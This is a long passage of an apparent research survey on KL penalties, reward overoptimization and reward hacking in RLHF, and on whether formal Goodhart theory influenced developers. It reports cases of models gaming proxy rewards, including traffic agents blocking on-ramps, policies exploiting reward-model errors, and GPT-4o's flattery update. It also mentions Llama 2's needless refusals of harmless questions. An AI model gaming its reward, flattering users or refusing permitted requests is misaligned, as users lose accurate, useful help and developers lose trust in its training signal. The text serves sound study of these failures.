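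They consider the failure likely in three situations where the error is heavy-tailed. In the first, the developer caps the KL divergence or steers it towards a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy can then gain the most reward for a given divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and using less of the divergence to improve quality. In the second, the developer applies a bounded function to the *average* reward, so that beyond some point the policy gains more by reducing its divergence. The third is any training that reaches very large proxy rewards, for which they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources. Bounding the reward of each answer prevents the failure but can cause harm where true rewards are extreme, as with a trading agent's profits.

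The theorems don't explain the overoptimization that developers have actually seen. If reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent of quality, optimizing harder should keep improving the outputs, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa's team thinks the most likely reason is that the errors depend on quality. A counterexample in the paper shows how much this matters. True quality is normal with a variance of 1. The reward model makes no error on very good or very bad answers, but makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Almost all the very highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so true quality stops improving at about one standard deviation above average. (The paper puts the limit at zero, but the highest scores favour the upper end of the mediocre range.)

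"Catastrophic Goodhart" concluded that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works with faulty rewards, which challenges the usual explanation of the penalty. The paper recommends a better-behaved reward and doesn't propose a new setting for $\beta$.

### A penalty derived from a theorem

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed replacing the KL penalty. Their definition of reward hacking covers only proxies that have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, such as the reference model. They reasoned that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind.

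One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed made the self-driving cars block the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but kept the cars behind them from ever getting on.

The correlation leads directly to a penalty. Measure the true reward $v$ and the proxy reward $u$ in standard deviations above the base policy's average. On the base policy's outputs, $u = r v + e$, where the error $e$ averages zero and has variance $1-r^2$. A different policy $\pi$ may favour outputs with large errors, but a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits its average error to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. The last factor is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far $\pi$ has moved:

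$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1.$$

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and training has raised the proxy by two standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward has risen by at least one standard deviation. If the divergence is 16, the lower bound is half a standard deviation below the base policy's true reward, so improvement is not guaranteed.

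Training can maximize the right-hand side of this inequality even though nobody can observe the true reward. In the original units, this means maximizing the average proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with

$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. At $r = 0.8$ the coefficient is $0.6\sigma$, and at $r = 0.99$ only $0.14\sigma$. Unlike the angle in Karwowski's stopping rule, which compares the rewards over all possible outputs, $r$ concerns only outputs that the base policy actually produces. A developer can estimate it from human ratings of a sample.

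The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to outputs that were rare under the base policy. Take a policy that always writes one particular output. If the base policy wrote that output one time in a thousand, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 32. If the base policy wrote it one time in a million, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.8, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises to 1,000. In the last row of the power-law table, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 10,000, as large as the gain in reward. The chi-squared penalty can therefore control even heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite. (A tail of exactly $t^{-2}$ just misses that condition.)

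Based on their theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, whereas RLHF penalizes changes in the probability of each action. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy on each action, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties on action probabilities can't generally guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two penalties are equivalent.

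Occupancy measures are too complex to compute directly in large environments, so the team trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate how much more often the new policy reached each situation.

### What the new penalty gained in RLHF

In the RLHF test, the team measured true reward with a gold reward model. They trained with five random seeds at each of several penalty strengths and reported the median true reward at the best strength.

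| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a collapse of more than seven points. The chi-squared penalty improved on the base policy by 0.57 points and the KL penalty by 0.44. The 0.13-point difference is smaller than the KL result's variation across seeds, so there is better evidence that chi-squared gives more consistent results than that it gives higher ones. The team searched over coefficients from $\sigma$ down to $\sigma/10{,}000$, so the experiment doesn't test whether the theorem's formula gives a good $\lambda$. They also didn't train a policy on the gold model as an upper benchmark, because they had found that a policy could exploit that model too.

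Occupancy measures made a bigger difference in other environments. In the diabetes simulator, the base policy scored −72.6 thousand, training with the usual KL penalty gave −73.4 thousand, and training with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures gave −47.6 thousand. These results may matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where one action affects what the model sees next.

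Among the formal results about bad proxies, this one leads most directly to a new training method. Laidlaw and colleagues used their definition to prove the theorem and based the penalty on the theorem, so for researchers who use that penalty the influence is at level 1 of the five-level scale. They also say their theorem justifies the regularization already used in RLHF, which is influence at level 4. They cite 2024 work by Huang and others that also recommended the chi-squared divergence, for a method of training directly on comparisons. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition and method. These are research papers rather than reports on released models.

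### Training reasoning models without the penalty

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO's designers had reward models in mind and kept the KL penalty, but they moved it from the reward into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to avoid complicating the comparison within each group. Lambert notes that developers have also used the penalty with verifiable rewards.

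In March 2025 three teams published training recipes without the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a reasoning model may have to move a long way. It concludes that the restriction is "not necessary". This argument shows that the penalty would hinder the training of a reasoning model, but not that it has no benefit.

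The next part of *DAPO* discusses reward hacking, but as a reason to use a rule-based reward instead of a reward model. The team also rewrote its mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, to reduce mistakes in checking. They dealt with reward error by choosing a better reward, and defended dropping the penalty separately. Their final model scored 50 on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, up from 30 for their first GRPO run. Removing the penalty isn't among the five changes they credit for the improvement.

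Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined the two arguments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They wrote that the penalty keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier's accuracy doesn't depend on outputs staying near the training data, so they dropped the penalty. They added that doing so saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model, and might improve performance.

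For that last point they cited *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared training a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the reward, a KL term in the loss, and neither. Training was most stable and final scores were highest with neither. The penalties also slowed training, used computing power and added settings to tune. Hu's team gave concern about reward hacking as a reason for using a reward that only checks the answer. They also left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their program couldn't check reliably. But they didn't use that concern to justify removing the penalty, and none of their 23 references is formal Goodhart work.

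Other teams were concerned about exploration, meaning whether the model tries solutions it would rarely have produced before. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, reports that when the Skywork-OR1 team used the penalty, the policy's divergence fell quickly towards zero and its AIME scores stopped improving much, so the team trained without it. The survey also reports that Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

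Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied exploration on a much smaller scale. They trained an 85-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Most errors came at a few critical tokens where the model had to do something new, such as copying the extra digit. The original model was unusually uncertain at these points. Despite the paper's title, the team kept the penalty and multiplied it at each token by

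$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

where $H$ is the original model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy, and $k$ is a chosen exponent. With $k = 10$, a token where the fraction is 0.99 keeps 90 percent of its penalty, while one where it is 0.6 keeps less than 1 percent.

The model trained this way clearly outperformed one with the ordinary penalty, which kept pulling the critical tokens back towards their old probabilities. The reward depended only on whether the sum was correct, so reward error couldn't explain the difference. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can slow learning even when the reward is perfect, though it tested only a tiny model on a simple task.

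By December 2025, dropping the KL penalty had become routine for some developers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, calls it "common practice" and cites *DAPO* among others. Its developers wanted less restricted updates and found that removing the penalty caused neither overoptimization nor instability. Their rewards covered general subjects and code as well as mathematics.

### Keeping it for stability

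Some teams found they couldn't train without a KL penalty. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to reason without giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. They compared runs with and without the penalty on a 104-billion-parameter version. Without it, the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. The variety of the model's output then collapsed, and the reward crashed.

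They therefore kept a weak penalty in the first stage, with a coefficient of 0.0001, and replaced the reference model with the latest copy of the policy every 400 steps. The penalty slowed drift but didn't tie the policy to its original distribution. A developer would want that tie if the reward were reliable only on that distribution. In the second stage they removed the penalty, saying it would restrict exploration.

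These results seem to contradict those of Hu and colleagues, who found training more stable without any penalty. The results probably differ because Hu's team updated the policy once for each batch of fresh answers, while Tang's initially split each batch into 16 parts and made an update for each. By the last update, the policy was no longer the one that had produced the answers. Tang's team also used an algorithm that strongly raises the probability of rare tokens. Neither paper tests this explanation.

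*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse in small models trained from scratch. When the reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO's errors increased during training unless the loss included a KL penalty. Because these models had no earlier training to protect or use as a reference, the penalty kept the policy near the recent copy that had generated the data.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but corrects its estimate. The usual estimate for a sampled token is $x - \ln x - 1$, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. This is accurate on average only if the current policy produced the sample, but in practice a slightly older copy did. The resulting error can be large when training updates the model. If the reference model gives a token a 10 percent probability and the policy gives it 0.01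 percent, then $x = 1{,}000$, and the usual estimate pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 999. The correction multiplies the estimate by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. When that ratio is near 1, the weight falls to about $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.9$.

In this case, mathematical work on sampling bias, not on bad proxies, changed a KL penalty in a major training run. Both DeepSeek's penalty and Ring-Zero's use KL divergence rather than chi-squared divergence.

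### Was reward error the reason?

If developers had kept the penalty mainly because reward models are unreliable, we would expect them to justify removing it by arguing that the new rewards are reliable. Only one of the seven teams in the table clearly made that argument.

| Source | Use of the penalty | Reasons given | Role of reward error in that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Removed | Reasoning models must move far | None, though it motivated the choice of reward |
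| Liu and colleagues | Removed | Checkable reward, memory, computation, perhaps better results | Main argument |
| Hu and colleagues | Removed | Better results, stability, speed, less tuning | None, though it motivated the choice of reward |
| Vassoyan and colleagues | Weakened at uncertain tokens | Exploration | None |
| *Olmo 3* | Removed | Common practice, less restricted updates | The team observed no overoptimization |
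| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varied by subject | Better results | None stated |
| Tang and colleagues | Kept at first, then removed | Stability, then exploration | None |

The developers of GLM-5 belong with the majority, since they wanted faster improvement. Silence about reward error is weak evidence, though, because a team that has just chosen a checkable reward to avoid reward hacking may think the connection too obvious to mention. The removals also coincided with the spread of such rewards. The penalty had several purposes from the start, so developers could stop needing it for one and keep it for another. Gao and colleagues had already given developers a reason to consider removing the penalty by finding that it didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

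Training that still relies on learned rewards is a better test, because a developer worried about reward error would be expected to keep a stronger penalty there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the penalty as typical when the reward comes from a reward model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* partly fits this pattern. Its developers trained the model on reasoning, tool use and general requests together, with rule-based rewards for the first two and a reward model for the third. They kept a KL penalty and found that mathematics, where a rule can check the answer, benefited from a weak penalty or none. Their only explanation was that different subjects benefit from different strengths.

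*Ring-Zero* is an exception. Rule-based checking grew unreliable as its problems became harder, so it switched to a language model that compared each answer with a reference solution. This judge can make mistakes that a policy might learn to exploit, yet the objectives for the second and third stages contain no KL penalty. The judge's task is easier than that of an ordinary reward model because it can see the right answer, but *Ring-Zero* doesn't give this as a reason for omitting the penalty.

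Formal Goodhart theory supports only part of Liu's argument. A program that checks the final answer can be perfectly accurate but still only a proxy for good reasoning, so the reward can still be hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. In *Ring-Zero*, the first stage produced correct answers with long and repetitive reasoning, partly because the loss favoured length. The team fixed this by retraining on the shortest correct solutions. The theorem on heavy tails supports checkable rewards more strongly. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no extreme values, and a divergence of 0.003 nats can raise its average by at most about 0.04, compared with 10,000 in the power-law example. Liu and colleagues didn't use that theorem. They cited Jaques's chatbot paper and the OpenAI summarizer for the claim that the penalty guards against reward error.

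## What do developers cite, and do they say the theory came afterwards?

Developers who release a model often publish a training report that describes its data, rewards and settings, and many of these reports give reasons for the limits on optimization. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) named Goodhart's law and relied on it as an adage to explain how Meta checked its chat models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew on what the team had seen in its own training runs to explain why it kept learned reward models out of the training for reasoning.

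### The reasons in ten reports

The table compares ten reports published between 2019 and 2026. The last column gives only what each team pointed to in support of its choice, not everything in its reference list.

| Report | Measure | Reason given | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | KL penalty, sometimes with a target KL | Varied outputs, valid reward scores, coherent text | Jaques's papers on KL control |
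| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | KL penalty | Varied outputs, summaries like those the reward model had seen | Jaques's 2019 paper |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | KL penalty | Overoptimization | Earlier OpenAI work |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Second reward model on split data, fresh comparisons | Robustness of the reward model | Analogy with training and test sets |
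| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | KL penalty | Stability, less reward hacking | Two OpenAI papers |
| The same report | Second, more general reward model | Goodhart's law | None |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | Rule-based rewards for reasoning | Reward hacking, cost of retraining | Their own observation |
| Google DeepMind on Gemma 3, 2025 | Averaged reward models | Better abilities, less harm | The WARM paper |
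| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | No KL penalty | Less restricted updates | Common practice, including *DAPO* |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025 | KL penalty varied by subject | Better results | Their own results |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Weak KL penalty, later none | Stability, then exploration | Their own runs |

These teams supported their choices with papers that had already used the method, or with their own results. None used a theorem about imperfect proxies. The first four reports appeared before October 2022, too early to cite Gao's measurements, but they could have cited Taylor, Everitt and colleagues, or Manheim and Garrabrant.

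The ten reports come from developers who publish enough detail to examine, so they are not a random sample. Developers that keep their methods secret may reason differently.

### Goodhart's law at Meta

Touvron's team trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of assistants with up to 70 billion parameters. They collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. As comparisons came in, they trained better reward models and used them to produce the next version of the assistant, for a total of five versions.

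On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the labelers' choice only 63.2 percent of the time. Agreement was 80.7 percent when labelers thought one answer was significantly better, but 54.7 percent when they saw almost no difference. These near-ties became much more common in later batches because the assistant more often produced two good answers. Later rounds therefore depended more on the kind of comparison that the reward model predicted worst.

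Combining the two scores added another source of error. The safety model supplied the reward if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness model supplied it. On the team's test data, 89 percent of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55 percent of the unsafe answers scored below it. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore earn a high reward for being helpful.

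In the first versions, the team sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the assistant to imitate it. Later they added PPO with a KL penalty, using a coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Because the team had standardized the reward scores, at a coefficient of 0.005 the penalty for moving 200 nats from the original policy equaled a reward gain of one standard deviation. They wrote that the penalty helped with stability and reduced reward hacking, as Stiennon's team and the InstructGPT team had observed.

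The PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and the team used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They didn't say which score they tracked on those prompts. If it came from the reward model used in training, this check could detect overfitting but not overoptimization.

The team also collected comparisons of the latest assistant's answers before each new round, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those in its training data. For this they cited a 2020 paper on generative adversarial networks for text, in which one network learns to distinguish generated text from human text while another learns to fool it. The paper's first author, Thomas Scialom, was also a senior author of the Llama 2 report.

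Touvron and colleagues cited the familiar wording of Goodhart's law when they described how they chose between candidate models. Human evaluation was slow and expensive, so they first compared candidates by their reward scores and later had people judge the major versions. To test the reward scores, they had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the scores matched the ratings well. But they were selecting models with the same kind of score they had used in training, so they added a more general reward model, trained on public comparison datasets. If the in-house score had kept rising while the general score fell, they would have had a warning.

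The team reported seeing no such divergence yet, and suggested that their repeated updates might be preventing it. Wolf's later experiments with retrained reward models make this explanation plausible. As a last check, the team had labelers compare answers from the new and previous assistants during the next round of data collection.

Among the ten reports, this is the clearest case of Goodhart's law changing what developers did, but the team needed only the adage, not a theorem, to justify a second measure. The reference list has no source for the law and no formal work on it. It also omits Gao's paper on overoptimization, which had appeared nine months earlier. A search for his surname could give a false match, because the list includes software by Leo Gao for testing language models.

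The second reward model may also not have been fully independent of the helpfulness model, which had itself trained partly on public datasets. The team kept those datasets in the mixture because they might improve generalization and prevent reward hacking. If the two models learned from some of the same comparisons, they could share errors, as could Anthropic's two models trained on split data.

The report also describes other differences between reward scores and quality. The assistant did better against ChatGPT when judged by the in-house reward models than when judged by GPT-4, although the latest version still had a win rate above 60 percent with GPT-4 as the judge. The team had expected the reward models to be biased towards the assistant. When they read the outputs, they also found that the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, even though the assistant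 was improving overall. They suspected forgetting, because they had trained that version only on samples from the second. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem.

The rhyming problem resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a proxy rises while something it leaves out gets worse. The team found the problem without using that model, and the remedy came from reinforcement learning practice.

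### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two models for its January 2025 release. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. R1 went through several further stages to make it readable and useful for general requests.

R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked the answer by matching a mathematical result or running code against tests. The other checked whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format. Guo and colleagues wrote that they avoided neural reward models for reasoning because of "our observation" that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. They added that retraining a reward model would take a lot of computing power and complicate training.

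Here the team says directly that experience motivated a design choice. The example also shows that concern about reward error can shape training without leading to a stronger KL penalty. The team used a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. They said they replaced it to balance exploration and stability.

R1-Zero trained with the rule-based reward for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

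No program can check the answers to requests such as creative writing, so the R1 team trained a helpfulness reward model for them on 66,000 pairs of answers. The team took several precautions against known biases. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the company, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The team kept only pairs where one answer was clearly preferred on average, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. The reward model then scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

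Even with these precautions, the team limited its use of preference models. The last reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the team added rewards from these models only in the final 400, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. This limit is an optimization budget measured in training steps instead of nats. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 26 times as long as those 400 steps.

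If the batch size stayed the same, those 400 steps covered about 205,000 answers, some of them to reasoning problems. Llama 2's longest PPO runs covered the same number, and Anthropic's two split-data reward models had begun to disagree after about 150,000 samples. The models, rewards and algorithms differed, so the similarity between these numbers may be a coincidence. DeepSeek reported what happened in longer training but gave no derivation for its figure.

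The evidence for reward hacking is a graph from a training run with the helpfulness reward model, which shows the reward rising while performance on CodeForces programming problems falls. The drop is a good reason to limit the training, but it doesn't prove that the model being trained was exploiting errors in the reward. Training on general requests could weaken programming ability even if the helpfulness scores were perfectly accurate. Human ratings of the same answers would distinguish these explanations.

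The final 400 steps appear to have avoided the problem. Between the checkpoint before this stage and the finished R1, the CodeForces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The score on ArenaHard, which uses a language model to judge responses to general requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. But ArenaHard is not an independent test here, because DeepSeek had used its judging prompt to create the comparisons for the helpfulness reward model. The CodeForces gain is better evidence that 400 steps was safe, although rewards for correct code in the same stage also contributed to it.

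Guo's team also explained why another method, the process reward model, had failed. This kind of model scores the individual steps of a solution, not just the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step or determine whether an intermediate step was correct. They also cited Gao's paper for the claim that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Gao's experiments don't support such a strong claim. They used reward models that scored whole answers, and quality improved before it declined, with less decline when the reward model was larger.

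Rule-based rewards also had weaknesses. The training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full accuracy reward 12.5 to 25 percent of the time. The answer key is exact, but the reward is only a proxy for sound reasoning. The team left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct.

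For tasks without a reliable checker, DeepSeek used supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Skalse and colleagues had recommended almost the same thing in 2022, which was to limit reward optimization or replace it with imitation. But DeepSeek's report bases the choice on the team's own failed runs, and someone who saw the same failures could reach the same policy without the theorem.

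### What practitioners say

John Schulman, who co-wrote Gao's paper, gave an invited talk on proxy objectives in RLHF at a machine learning conference in 2023. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert says Schulman named three sources of error. Approximation error means that the reward model can't represent people's preferences perfectly. Estimation error means that it has overfitted its training data. Lambert describes optimization error as training the policy too hard against the reward model.

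These three terms are standard in statistical learning theory, where the last one usually means that training stopped short of the best solution. In RLHF, stopping short can keep the policy from getting worse. The terms help an engineer ask where a failure came from, but they don't specify how much optimization is safe.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, cite the same talk for faults seen in ChatGPT, including verbosity, self-doubt, repeated phrases and needless refusals. They explain such faults with objective mismatch, a concept from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and then uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions, because it may be accurate about things that don't matter for the task.

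Lambert and Calandra describe three parts of RLHF that developers train or design separately: the reward model, the policy and the evaluations. A reward model may predict held-out comparisons well but be a poor target for training. A policy may earn a high reward but do badly on evaluations, and the evaluations may miss what users want. Developers often assume that improving one part will improve the others, but Lambert and Calandra point out that nobody has proved this.

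They trace part of the problem to engineers' habit of taking a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. With large models, teams may also use extra compute to look for a stable run in which the reward keeps rising. Choosing that run is another form of best-of-$n$, applied to whole training runs instead of answers. A KL penalty inside each run doesn't limit this selection.

The developers cite Gao's experiments on overoptimization. For partial remedies, they cite the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, the averaged models of Ramé and colleagues, and Moskovitz's constrained training. Like Jaques's team, they took their main concept from an older part of reinforcement learning. They used it to explain problems in models already in use.

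Lambert's textbook chapter opens with a "core lesson" from heavy use of reinforcement learning, which is that it is a very strong optimizer. The lecture comes closest to saying that theory followed practice. It describes a recurring pattern in RLHF runs, where reward keeps climbing after other evaluations have begun to fall, and then says that Gao and colleagues "formalized" it, which places the runs first. But Gao's formulas are curves fitted to experiments, so this is testimony that practice came before measurement more than that it came before theorems.

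In the chapter, Lambert writes that overoptimization is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. Skalse's theorem would be a natural citation for a similar claim, but it isn't among the chapter's 17 references. The only formal result on bad proxies among them is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, which Lambert cites to support the point that the consequences of misaligned models are growing. No method in the chapter depends on this result, so its influence there rates level 5 on the five-level scale.

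Lambert's explanation of one prominent failure changed over time. Llama 2-Chat became known for refusing to answer harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Linux process. Touvron's team had warned that the model's safety training sometimes went too far. Lambert and Calandra counted such refusals among the signs of objective mismatch. In the later chapter, Lambert says it is inaccurate to blame the training method, because the developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and other abilities.

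The remedy depends on the cause. If the policy exploited errors in the reward model, less optimization would help. If the labelers had been told to prefer caution, the reward model correctly reflected their instructions, and Meta needed to change the instructions or the data. Meta's second reward model might not have revealed the problem in either case, since public comparisons could favor caution too.

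A more recent failure suggests that knowing about overoptimization is not enough to prevent it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse almost anything they said, then withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the team had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during training. Automated tests looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for flattery.

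OpenAI had published the leading measurements of overoptimization more than two years earlier. From those, the team could have expected trouble from a new proxy, but not flattery in particular. The practical lesson was to test for flattery. The formal results are no more specific than the measurements. Hackability, for example, means that a harmful change of policy exists, but it doesn't identify the change.

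### The penalty in textbooks

Recent teaching materials, such as *RLHF Deciphered* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tend to present the KL penalty as a response to reward error. In his lecture, Lambert calls it the main lever against overoptimization in practice. He is describing current use, not history, but a student could easily infer that this was the penalty's original purpose.

This order works well for teaching. A student who has just seen a policy produce gibberish with a high reward can immediately understand why a developer would keep the policy near the reference model. The historical route through melody generation, control costs and overestimated values in a chatbot would take much longer to explain.

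Not all training reports narrowed the explanation in this way. Touvron and colleagues cited the InstructGPT paper, which gave overoptimization as the only reason, but they still mentioned stability first. Some textbook introductions leave out this practical reason.

Lambert writes in a textbook chapter that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues tested this and found no such benefit. Their result may not hold for other training settings, but Lambert gives no measurement that contradicts it. Lambert also suggests larger policies as a remedy, although in Gao's experiments the larger policy peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

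### What theorists claim for their own results

Theorists often present RLHF as something to explain, even though they have a reason to emphasize their influence on practice. Korbak and colleagues offered their Bayesian account as a better way to understand the KL penalty, which developers already used. Kwa and colleagues asked whether that penalty could explain why RLHF works with faulty rewards. Skalse and colleagues used the success of OpenAI's summarizer as evidence about how often hackable rewards cause trouble in practice.

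Some theorists aimed to change training. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule, Laidlaw and colleagues derived a penalty, and Aouad and colleagues proposed increasing the KL budget as the data grows. These proposals date from 2023 or later, when the practices they would change were already common.

Taylor's quantilizers are the main case where the theory came first. Taylor proposed them as a way to limit optimization before RLHF was applied to language models, and they included an adjustable parameter. But the early RLHF teams adopted KL control instead and cited earlier work that had used it.

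### Could theory have shaped practice without citations?

The best evidence against a simple "practice first" account is that some of the people who developed RLHF had already written about reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and others. Amodei and Christiano later co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons and both of OpenAI's first language-model papers on RLHF. Schulman co-wrote the WebGPT paper and the paper reporting Gao's measurements.

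"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discussed Goodhart's law and suggested combining several rewards, such as by averaging them or taking the minimum, but warned that the same bad behaviour might exploit all of them. Christiano's team averaged three learned rewards in 2017, and Eisenstein's team documented errors shared by all the members of an ensemble in 2023. Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author of the 2016 paper, later worked on the experiments that Anthropic's team cited for reward hacking.

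This makes it very likely that informal Goodhart reasoning influenced RLHF, at least in which problems developers watched for. It is much weaker evidence that formal theory did, because the 2016 paper is a research agenda and proves no theorem about proxies. It also doesn't show that developers chose a particular method because of the agenda. Christiano's team said it kept the ensemble because it had helped in early experiments.

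David Krueger provides a closer link to a theorem, because he co-wrote both the hackability paper and the paper on reward model ensembles. Knowing that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable could have encouraged him and his co-authors to look for a defence.

But the theorem gives no reason to choose an ensemble as that defence. Coste's worst-case rule gives each answer the lowest of its scores, so the combined score is itself a reward function. Under Skalse's theorem, it is as hackable as a single reward model's score unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or either the combined score or the true reward is constant. The same is true of the mean and the variance-penalized score. An ensemble may reduce how much true reward the policy loses, but the theorem doesn't measure that. Shared authorship is therefore moderate evidence that theory influenced the choice of topic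 and weak evidence that it influenced the method.

Developers took some of their vocabulary from safety research, but mainly from informal writing rather than formal theory. Meta's and DeepSeek's teams both use "reward hacking", a term safety researchers have used since at least 2016, to mean that a trained model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward while doing worse at what people want. They did not adopt Skalse's formal definition, which can apply even if no training run ever produces this behaviour.

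Theory also played a small part in the measurements that developers now cite, since Gao and colleagues used the regressional effect to interpret their curves. But they could have measured overoptimization without the theorem about normal errors, and when DeepSeek's team cited Gao for the dangers of a process reward model, it was relying on an experimental finding.

Published reasons may omit the real ones, and this is the hardest possibility to exclude. Llama 2 shows that this can happen with Goodhart's law as an adage. The team acted on it without citing a source, and if they had left out the one sentence that mentions it, nobody could have found the influence from the reference list. A researcher who learned the same lesson from a colleague might not think to mention it.

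Using a theorem is more likely to leave evidence, because it usually requires a measurement or a formula. A developer who set the fraction $q$ of a quantilizer from Taylor's bound would need to estimate how often the base distribution causes harm. Laidlaw's penalty requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Meta and DeepSeek published KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 without publishing a derivation. A team that tried a few values or copied an earlier setting would get round numbers like these, but it could also have rounded a calculated value.

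The papers by Jaques's and Coste's teams also cite theory from other fields freely. If these teams had taken a method from a theorem about proxies, they would have had no obvious reason to hide it. Commercial laboratories do have reasons to keep methods private, so the lack of such a citation in their reports is much weaker evidence that theory had no influence. Dated design documents, or interviews with the people who chose the settings, could reveal influence that the published papers leave out.
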